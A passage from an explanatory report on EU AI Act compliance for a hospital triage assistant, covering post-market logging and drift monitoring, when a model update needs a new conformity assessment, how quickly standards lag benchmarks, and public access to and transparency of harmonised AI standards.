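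### Logs and monitoring after release

A test report describes the assistant on the day of the test, so the company needs logs to find out how it behaves later. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and prEN 18229-1, the draft standard on logging, supports the Act. For each patient, the company could record the time, the model version, the label, whether the pulse rule was triggered and whether the nurse changed the result. The Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

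The model version is probably the most useful entry, though it is easy to forget. If harm increases in April, the company can check whether the increase began with the March update or with a new group of nurses.

Logs record what the assistant did, but not whether it was right. Suppose nurses overruled 3 per cent of "not urgent" labels in spring and 6 per cent in autumn. The assistant may have become worse, or the nurses may have become more careful. To find out which, the company has to ask doctors to review some of the records.

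Noticing that the assistant has become less accurate takes more work than it seems. In the company's first test, 12 of the 1,452 patients (0.8 per cent) whom the assistant marked "not urgent" were urgent. If doctors review 200 such labels a month, they will find one or two mistakes on average. If the assistant starts to miss twice as many urgent patients, they will find about three, which could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change, they would need to review about 1,000 labels. The company can save effort by looking first at patients who came back within two days, but it then needs the hospital to share what happened to them.

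*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, 2026) distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, which cover whether a system still works, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with the system, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. The difficulties it describes include detecting a gradual decline in performance and piecing together logs scattered across different systems.

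The triage company will meet both. The supplier holds some logs, the company holds others, and the hospital holds the patient records. Monitoring how people interact with the system matters as much here as monitoring the model, because the 90 per cent criterion depends on the nurses' second look.

NIST's report describes problems but does not set requirements, so the company cannot use it as a checklist. European guidance may help. The AI Act requires a plan for monitoring after sale, and the Commission has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The company should write its plan before the template is published, since the data sources and the people responsible are unlikely to depend on it.

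### When an update calls for a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose. The definition does not depend on the size of the software change, so adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions could be a substantial modification if it makes the model miss more heart attacks.

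| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larger text on the screen | Probably not | It does not affect compliance, provided nurses can still read and overrule the label |
| New model version, tested under a plan in the original documents | Probably not, if it passes | The company planned for the change |
| New model version without such a plan | Probably, if it may affect accuracy | Nobody has shown that the earlier result still holds |
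| Use for children | Yes | The intended purpose has changed |

If the company plans for updates in its first assessment, an assessor can judge the update procedure once instead of judging every update. The company could state that it will accept a new model version only after testing it against the same criterion on at least 400 urgent patients whose notes nobody has used before, and after a separate test for patients who speak the local language badly. It should also say which changes the plan doesn't cover, such as a switch to another supplier's model.

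A weak plan could become a loophole if a company describes its future changes so broadly that none would ever count as unplanned. An assessor should not accept a plan as vague as "We may improve the model from time to time", but might accept one that specifies a test and a pass mark.

The plan works only if the supplier cooperates. The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and an authority can fine them if they don't. The triage company should ask for advance notice of every update and the right to keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one. Without that right, the company could also lose its grace period. If the supplier withdraws the old model and the replacement significantly changes the assistant's design, the company has to comply with all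 the high-risk rules at once.

### The pace of standards and the pace of tests

EN 18286 took 41 months from the first request to its citation. Tests of general-purpose models can become outdated in less time. When Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. Twenty-two months later, in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with the help of tools, which may account for part of the gain.

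If a committee had written a standard in early 2025 requiring developers to add safeguards once a model scored 40 per cent on that exam, and the standard had taken as long as EN 18286, it would gain legal effect in mid-2028. By then, the threshold would probably not distinguish between models.

Quality management requirements go out of date more slowly than tests do, because a company will still need to record its tests and investigate its failures in 2030. This is the main argument for having a stable standard that sets the process and refers to tests that a smaller group can replace. The standard could require a provider to use a test from a current list, with unseen items, a stated confidence interval and a rule for passing. The body that maintains the list could review it every six months.

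This arrangement has a legal weakness in Europe. The Commission checks a standard before citing it, and the presumption of conformity depends on that check. If the test can be replaced later, companies would get a legal benefit from a text the Commission has never reviewed. A provider could also argue that it followed the list as it stood when it started testing. The list would need dates, a transition period and a quick review by the Commission, which would make updates somewhat slower.

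Changing tests also makes results harder to compare. Suppose the assistant misses 24 of 400 urgent patients on the old notes and a later version misses 36 of 400 on new ones. Sensitivity has fallen from 94 to 91 per cent, either because the later version is worse or because the new notes are harder. Running both versions on both sets of notes would separate these explanations. This takes little time for the triage assistant but much more for an agent that needs hours for each task.

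The tests on the list could also become poor while the standard keeps its authority, so that a provider follows a respected process but applies a useless test. The standard should therefore specify when to retire a test, for instance when the leading systems all score within the margin of error of each other or when its items have leaked.

With those precautions, the division seems right for general-purpose models. It is less urgent for triage. The 90 per cent criterion comes from how much harm the company will accept, so better models do not make it obsolete. The notes need replacing when hospitals change how they write or when a model may have seen them, but they go out of date more slowly and predictably than tests for general-purpose models.

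### Paying to read rules with legal effect

The triage company has to buy EN 18286 before it can follow it. A hospital or patients' group that wants to know what the standard requires has to buy it too. Standards bodies sell their documents partly to pay for producing them.

The complaint is that a cited standard works as part of the law, which people should be able to read without paying. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, in a case brought by two organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. The European Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law when it is cited, which for EN 18286 was on 14 October.

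Having a right to request a standard is not as good as finding it published next to the law it supports. A small company deciding whether to enter the market should not have to file a request to learn which requirements it would have to meet. Losing sales revenue from the cited standards is a real problem, but there are fairly few of them, and public funding could replace that revenue. The Commission already gives grants for work on AI standards.

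Secrecy during drafting is harder to judge. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see who the experts worked for. The Commission replied that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. But the Commission had no official figures, and a survey does not show who a consultant's clients are.

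The Commission also argued that the court's ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, because a draft has no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman had noted, when opening the next stage of the inquiry, that the court took no position on such documents. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) still announced a request for more openness.

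Publishing the names of the experts' employers and clients would be an easy improvement. Readers could judge whether a lenient clause came from someone who stood to gain from it, and the standards bodies would not have to give away any documents. The case for publishing full minutes is less clear, since experts may speak less frankly if competitors can quote them.

None of this applies to the test items, which have to stay hidden from the companies whose products they test. The rules for the test can still be public, including the number of patients, the pass mark and how doctors agree on labels.
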